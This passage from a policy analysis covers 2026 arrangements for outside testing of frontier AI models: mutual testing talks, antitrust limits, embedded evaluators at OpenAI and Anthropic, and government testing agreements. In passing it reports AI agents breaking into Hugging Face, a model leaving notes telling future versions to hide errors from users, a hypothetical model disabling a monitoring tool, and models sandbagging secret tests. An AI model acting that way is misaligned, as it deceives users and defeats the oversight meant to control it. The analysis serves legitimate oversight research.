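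Accounts disagree about what became of the deal. Rai describes the negotiations as ongoing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting and writes that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* places the lawyers' work early in 2026 and cites a person familiar with the talks, who said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment, and neither has since announced a signed contract. The talks most likely lapsed, though the companies may have signed without announcing it.

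Even if the two companies had signed the contract, it would mostly have repeated the 2025 exercise. It offered the same access, and it would not have covered the models that escaped in July 2026 because OpenAI had not released them. But it would have made access an obligation, so a company that cut off the other's access could have faced a claim for breach.

At a conference in September 2026, Elon Musk proposed a much broader arrangement, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, his own company xAI and three or four leading Chinese developers would run their safety tests on one another's models before release. He argued that companies now assess their own models, and that competitors would at least raise the alarm. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he admitted the rival developers had not accepted. Sam Altman of OpenAI instead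 backed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside each company.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Through the Frontier Model Forum, developers can cooperate without opening their models to one another. Amazon and Meta have joined its four founders. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats involving these models, and capabilities that cause concern. The agreement focuses on risks to national security and public safety.

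Under the agreement, a member that discovers a new way around safeguards can warn the others before criminals use it widely. The agreement does not set up a programme for members to test each other's models. The Forum is not a regulator, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much its members share or whether any have withheld a warning.

It mainly publishes technical reports. Its 2025 reports described how developers assess dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. Such reports can make later rules more precise by giving companies and officials a common vocabulary, but they record existing practice and leave each member to decide what to adopt. Three of the founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also planned a new standards body and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety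 Group Takes Shape*.

### What antitrust law puts at risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, including those between competitors. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits, but judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) examines which approach would apply to cooperation on AI safety.

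Felstead's hardest case is a coordinated pause, in which developers would tell one another when a model failed a safety threshold, stop developing that type of model together, and resume once they had reduced the risk. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement among competitors to limit output, which the Sherman Act is meant to prevent. A company that pauses alone avoids this legal risk because it has made no agreement.

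OpenAI's charter shows how hard it can be to distinguish a company's own decision from an agreement between competitors. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But assistance presumably requires the other project's consent, and Felstead argues that this could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors.

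Joint work on test methods carries much less risk because it resembles ordinary research cooperation and leaves each company free to decide what to release and when. The table uses this reasoning to rate the commercial and legal drawbacks of five kinds of exchange. The ratings are rough, since Felstead stresses that the details of an agreement would decide any real case.

| What competitors would exchange | Antitrust risk | Commercial cost |
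|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Low | Small; rivals learn how a company looks for faults |
| Test results on released models | Low | Unflattering comparisons |
| Reports of safety incidents | Low to moderate, depending on what else the reports reveal | Damage to reputation, possible lawsuits |
| Access to unreleased models | Uncertain; rivals learn about future products | High; rivals also learn about weaknesses and may copy abilities |
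| Release dates or a joint pause | High | Lost sales, especially if someone outside the agreement keeps going |

A contract among developers to delay an unsafe release could solve their prisoner's dilemma, but it is also the kind of contract a court is most likely to strike down under antitrust law. A statute ordering every developer to wait would avoid this problem because competitors would not have to agree with one another. Antitrust law may therefore prevent shared testing from leading to a private agreement on releases, but still allow it to lead to public law.

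Felstead proposes ways to reduce the antitrust uncertainty. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already directs courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for temporary pauses that are triggered by specific dangers and open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust liability.

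Other remedies would not need Congress. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They could issue new ones that cover safety research. Developers could also submit a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask how the department would apply the law to it.

In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company under the Sherman Act, alleging an agreement to slow AI. Amodei had called for the industry to slow the development of the most powerful models, and Altman and Musk had voiced support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had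 said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Filing a lawsuit does not show that it has merit, and this one concerns the pace of development, not model testing.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to safety cooperation between airlines but gave no details. His confidence is easy to understand if the work concerns test methods and incidents, but it would be harder to defend if the companies were agreeing on release dates.

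A bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, is narrower than a general waiver. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. This would make it safer to share warnings like those covered by the Forum's agreement. As Claims Journal describes the bill, it would not protect a joint pause.

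Some of the suspicion is justified. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objects that calls for stricter safety could let the leading companies set the rules for everyone else and preserve their lead. Two large developers that certified each other could do the same if customers began demanding a certificate that smaller companies could not afford. An exemption would be easier to justify if it required open methods and let outsiders take part.

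### Antitrust or rivalry?

Antitrust law better explains the absence of joint pauses than the stall in mutual testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, months after the antitrust agencies had withdrawn their guidelines. The companies then went back to their lawyers to negotiate a contract for further testing.

The law may still have limited their testing. Felstead suggests that they may have tested only public models in 2025 because they feared scrutiny. SBS reports that Amodei has also worried that cooperation between leading developers could breach antitrust law. OpenAI's confidence that joint testing is legal would do little to help it go ahead if its partner's lawyers disagreed.

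Commercial rivalry would explain the same limit even if the law posed no obstacle. A company that tests an unreleased model learns what its competitor is about to sell and where that product fails. With enough access, it can also train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation. The draft contract's ban on keeping data would have addressed this worry, and Anthropic had already cut off OpenAI's commercial access once over alleged misuse. These facts make rivalry more plausible than the law as the main obstacle to deeper testing, though neither company has said so.

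Liability could either discourage mutual testing or strengthen it. Musk predicted that a developer would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. Ehsan infers that lawyers would rather not have the warning in writing, and that whoever joins first takes on a risk that others avoid. But the same threat would make a warning risky to ignore, which would give mutual testing some of the force it now lacks, at least for companies that had already agreed to take part.

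Cost also matters, and Anthropic cited it in August 2025, before the contract talks and the lawsuit, when it predicted that coordinated testing would stay small. An independent evaluator can spread the cost of this work over several developers. It can also test an unreleased model without showing it to a competitor, which eases the antitrust problem. The companies' turn to outside evaluators in 2026 therefore fits all of these explanations.

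If Congress protected safety testing between competitors, the companies' response would help show whether antitrust law or rivalry and cost better explains the limits on access. If they then opened unreleased models to one another, antitrust would have mattered more than it now appears. If they still offered only the access that any paying customer can buy, rivalry and cost would be the better explanation, and only a duty to admit testers would be likely to change their behavior.

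## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Dario Amodei's 12 September 2026 plan for slowing AI development began with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to internal models, data and staff. He pledged to give them employee-level access at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies also promised evaluators some freedom to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei wanted them to report key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

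These pledges left many details open, including which employee's level of access evaluators should have, which staff they may question and who decides what to cut from their reports. Companies and evaluators had to settle these details in contracts, and those contracts can make part of the testing enforceable without a law.

People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that an evaluator's staff would carry trade secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed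 to have progressed.

Part of the problem is that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A model's internal design, for example, is valuable to competitors and also affects whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

### What evaluators could see before the pledges

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4. In these tests, outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular ability, such as hacking or planning laboratory work. They learn how a model behaves under test, but usually much less about how the company trained it or uses it internally.

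METR had begun to get more than this by early 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating developers. Each developer then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

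The pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 went further. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, their two researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards, including in its system for monitoring agents.

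OpenAI received a 61-page report with detailed criticism, and the public got a broad summary in October. The pilot's terms barred the evaluators from independently disclosing what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it actually used, but they had not verified the fixes, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

### OpenAI's four agreements

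On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

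Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists all of the pilot's terms. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the other announcements at length, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of Apollo's access. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and a dash means no term was reported.

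| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind; a second study, of monitoring, is only provisionally agreed | Whether OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training are adequate | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
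| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, code, data and approved staff | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw written reasoning; selected tests and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Payment | — | — | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
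| Publication | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | — | Its own report, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
| Disputes | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, its executives, then a board committee | — |
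| Power to delay a release | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The agreements differ in how much freedom they give the evaluator. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

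Transluce's work could be the most closely tied to release decisions. It plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses safety tests to decide whether a model is ready for the public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). The study would show whether test results influence releases, but Transluce would still have no say in those releases.

### How Apollo's terms work

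Six Apollo researchers will assess four claims about OpenAI's models. Two are that training did not reward subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to undermine the rules and controls meant to govern it, and that demanding tests do not provoke it. The researchers will also check whether models have attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The concern has some basis, since UA.News reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors from users.

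To assess the claim about training, Apollo can examine relevant code and data, see which behaviour earned rewards, read the available reasoning and question checkpoints. It can do this only for the models, periods and claims it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it would look bad.

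Suppose an Apollo researcher finds a log in which a model seems to have disabled a monitoring tool, and an approved engineer tells her that his team has seen the same thing twice before. Apollo can publish his remark only if it has a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent evidence, such as records of the two earlier cases. If those cases happened outside the agreed period, Apollo may be unable to get the records.

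If OpenAI declines to attest to the engineer's remark, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove the log from its finished draft as confidential. Apollo can still publish its conclusion and explain how the redaction affects readers' ability to assess it. Nothing in the reported terms would stop OpenAI from releasing the model in the meantime.

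Some of these terms create obligations. OpenAI would break its agreement if it withheld the log only because the log was embarrassing. But Apollo would have to show that this was the reason, and OpenAI could say that the log exposed a trade secret. In Abbott and colleagues' framework, the contract creates an obligation, but its grounds for withholding material are imprecise and it delegates little authority to third parties. The reported terms include no outside arbitrator. The dispute procedure that Transluce describes ends with the Safety and Security Committee, a board oversight committee of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

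In practice, the evaluators' main sanction against a developer that breaches its contract is publicity. A court could award damages, but an evaluator that lost a few weeks of access would struggle to put a monetary value on the loss. A developer whose trade secrets leaked could probably claim far more. The contracts may therefore constrain the evaluators more than the developer.

### METR inside Anthropic

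Anthropic had announced its arrangement with METR a month earlier, on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

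Apollo must work from a list of approved employees, but Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted information.

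In return, METR's team accepted binding confidentiality agreements. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture because its evaluators may also work for other developers. It says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

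Anthropic compares the arrangement to supervisors placing resident examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a public authority, whereas METR works under terms it negotiated with the company it is examining.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

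In November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the abilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with wide uncertainty. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore cannot check one of the report's most important arguments, though they know that evidence is missing. METR could not have told them this under the terms of the summer pilot at OpenAI.

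Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, in her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety framework, the company had already crossed the framework's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. An evaluator's employee could therefore publicly contradict a developer on a central question, but the reported terms do not require Anthropic to accept her reading or act on it.

Other developers have endorsed the idea of embedded evaluators, but there is less evidence that they have acted on it. The open letter discussed below cites supportive posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

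### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Six days after Amodei's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it at first, and Reuters later counted more than 200 signatories. The letter sets five conditions for such arrangements: independent evaluators, a range of organisations and viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a highly privileged employee.

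OpenAI chose a good range of organisations, with four that have different specialities, while Anthropic has given its highest level of access to only one.

The positions are reversed on access. The letter allows exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. These cover Anthropic's exclusion of customer data but not its exclusion of model architecture. Transluce states that its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. According to UA.News, Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

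The letter would also let companies redact reports for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. OpenAI's right to request the removal of "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is wider, because almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is even harder to reconcile with the letter. Only insiders can examine those models, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face included models that OpenAI had not released.

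However, Transluce can take its concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete findings. This access partly meets the demand in the letter for unfiltered communication with a company's board. It could matter if the committee used the findings to restrain the company, but the agreement does not require the committee to do so.

The reported terms show less evidence of protection from retaliation than of any other condition. The letter asks for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after unwelcome findings. It also asks companies and others to standardise, codify and enforce such conditions, which private contracts cannot do for the whole industry.

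None of the five conditions would let an evaluator delay a release, so even with full compliance the developer would still decide whether to release. Evaluators would have a better chance of finding a problem and telling the public about it. In the game of two developers, that raises the chance of detection without setting a penalty.

### Why critics say OpenAI fell short

Critics compared the November agreements with what Altman had said in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because staff can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's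 list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can approve the members of some evaluation teams and set different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article describes match those in Transluce's announcement. The article also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will cover less than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

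OpenAI attributes the limits to confidentiality and inexperience. Confidentiality is its reason for the list of approved staff, the redactions and the screening of evaluators for security risks and conflicts of interest. On inexperience, a spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, argued that evaluators would have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are assessing.

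The argument from inexperience is partly persuasive, because a short pilot can reveal practical problems before a company opens more of its systems. The terms have also improved since the summer, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. But the evaluators had published conditions two months before OpenAI announced its agreements, so the company already had proposals to consider. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI broke with Altman's promise, at least for now. He notes that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord without mentioning the more demanding pledge.

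Nobody could make Altman deliver the pledged employee-level access in November. Transluce has a contractual claim to the access OpenAI granted it, but that access is much more limited.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The question of how freely employees may speak to evaluators became more serious after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher.

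According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators identified that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and later hired him. OpenAI had appointed Korbak to the team that worked with METR on the investigation, and he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and the messaging app Signal. Balesni had separately sent Greenblatt a proposal that developers should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he removed company secrets first.

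On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak within weeks. Its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three.

OpenAI says the dismissed researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not punish them for raising safety concerns. A spokesperson added that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Wang says OpenAI told her it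 was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, although she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access. The spokesperson said the access itself was not a problem. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss employees who leak its designs, and a safety researcher can leak them as easily as anyone else. But the effect on evaluation does not depend entirely on who is right. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Apollo's list of approved employees provides one. It may protect the employees on it but discourage everyone else from coming forward.

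### Evaluators who depend on access

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that loses access can no longer do this work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if no one says so openly.

METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face break-in. Their investigation began as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by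 their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

Refusing payment, as Transluce did, only partly removes an evaluator's incentive to please the company. Transluce hopes for a larger assessment in 2027 with broader access. SecureBio is in a similar position at Anthropic, which will consider giving it more access and publication rights after its current review. Either evaluator could lose these opportunities if the company is unhappy with its work.

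Goodfire has a different potential conflict. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still improve safety by finding faults during training, but the public should not treat its work as equivalent to an independent audit.

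Evaluators have spoken out even though they depend on AI companies for access. METR and Redwood's report on the break-in set off much of the public alarm about AI in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI still signed another agreement with METR in November. A regulator or some other body would have to assign evaluators or guarantee their access before anyone could tell how much more they would say if they did not need companies to invite them back.

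### Do companies act on the findings?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, provides the broadest evidence on what follows from outside testing. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings and classed 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.

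The researchers then looked for a response to each of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. 154 findings (86%) had no such response.

The study measures only what outsiders can confirm, so companies did not necessarily ignore 86% of the findings. A developer may fix a fault quietly, or announce a safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. The gap between confirmed responses and what companies actually did could be large. If, hypothetically, companies had quietly dealt with half of those 154 findings, they would have responded to 102 of the 179, or 57%.

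The counts could also overstate the evaluators' effect, because a company may credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, and a published mitigation may not work. The researchers also had to judge which findings were serious and which responses were proportionate, and others might judge differently. Casper had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in September, so he was not neutral about the need for stronger outside evaluation. Critics can at least use the definitions and counts to dispute particular cases.

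The sample ends in August 2026, so it provides little evidence about the embedded evaluations that followed the September pledges. Closer access might produce a better record, since an evaluator inside the company can discuss a fault with the people who can fix it. The summer pilot offers some support for this, because OpenAI said it helped strengthen the company's safeguards. But the evaluators had not checked the repairs, so the only public evidence of the improvement is OpenAI's statement.

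The study also traced the 211 adverse findings into public policy and documented some uptake for 40 of them, about 19%, but only one case involved binding action. This count probably understates the evaluations' influence, because legislation is slow and many evaluations may help shape a general testing law that cites none of them. Still, it provides little evidence that individual findings regularly lead to binding rules. Casper and his co-authors propose formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport. The reported contracts of 2026 deal mostly with access and publication, and none of their known terms requires a developer to respond to an evaluator's findings.

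## Government institutes that test models by agreement

Taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI, so a developer cannot cut their funding after an unwelcome result. Government testers can also draw on classified information that private evaluators rarely see. But neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model. Both rely on agreements, and a developer that signs one still decides when to release its model.

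### How a testing agreement works

An agreement sets up a standing relationship before any particular model is ready. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024 with the institute that later became CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their central term was that NIST would receive access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release, as quoted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress.

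Many of the models that CAISI receives have reduced safeguards, which makes its tests more informative. When a model refuses a hacking request, testers learn little about whether it could carry the request out, and a criminal who got around the refusal could use the model's full ability. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, specialists from other agencies may take part in the tests and give feedback through a joint task force, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

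If testers find, a week before launch, that a model can break into a type of system that hospitals use, they tell the developer and probably other agencies. The developer can then postpone the launch, add a safeguard or go ahead. The announcement describes the results as "voluntary product improvements" and sets no minimum testing period and no procedure for a serious finding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so the public may never hear of the problem.

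On these terms, the institute's influence depends on persuading the developer or alerting an agency that has legal powers of its own.

### The American agreements from 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic signed their voluntary testing agreements in 2024, an order by President Biden also required AI companies to submit their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to CIO Dive. The agreements outlasted the order because a president could cancel it on his own, while the agreements needed only two willing parties.

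The new administration renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, reframed its mission around standards and coordination with industry instead of safety evaluation. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI then renegotiated the two agreements to fit the administration's priorities.

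On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation, and nothing public indicates that the agreements ended. But outsiders who wanted to hold the parties to the agreements no longer had the official description of them.

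By then Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was very good at finding software vulnerabilities, had changed the administration's view of testing. CIO Dive credits the model's debut with forcing the White House to consider a new role in evaluating AI. Anthropic had not yet released Mythos to the public, so officials were probably reacting to tests and limited use, not to an accident. This is some of the better evidence that measuring a risk can be enough to make a government act. The result was an executive order, issued seven weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face became public, but the order made testing voluntary.

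### The order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

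The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public release. A developer that planned to give its model to power companies on 31 March could give the government access from 1 March, and the public might get the model weeks after the power companies do. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered five days would still comply with the order.

Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, after executives and some of his advisers objected to its review period of up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult. Under the earlier draft, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and already held the testing agreements, would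 therefore have had no named role in designing the new scheme.

| | Agreements with CAISI | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that have signed | Developers that choose to |
| What the government tests | Abilities and risks that affect national security | Advanced hacking abilities |
| Timing | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
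| Who decides which models matter | The developer and CAISI | The director of the NSA |
| After a serious finding | Feedback to the developer | No power to block the release; officials may help choose early users |

The order's testing section cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, under the order's own terms, and the order creates no rights enforceable in court. By the measures of Abbott and colleagues, it contains almost no obligation but a fair amount of delegation, because the NSA alone decides which models cross the threshold. Outsiders cannot judge the order's precision because the threshold is classified.

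The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The hacking tasks are kept secret with good reason, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn from them. Those concerns apply less well to the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and who receives the results.

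*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the lasting mechanisms it creates, including the NSA's benchmarks and a review period that the government manages. A later Congress could use both to make testing compulsory. That would follow the stepwise path from soft to hard law that Abbott and Snidal describe, though testing under the order is still voluntary.

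### How the government held back Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could restrict a model without the developer's consent. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had received a directive under export control law, which limits the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The directive barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models worldwide.

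Anthropic suggested that the directive might rest on a misunderstanding about security flaws in Fable 5. It then worked with the government on the risks. In late June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that these efforts had "yielded significant progress" and allowed the company to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the next day it restored access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Customers had been without the model for almost three weeks.

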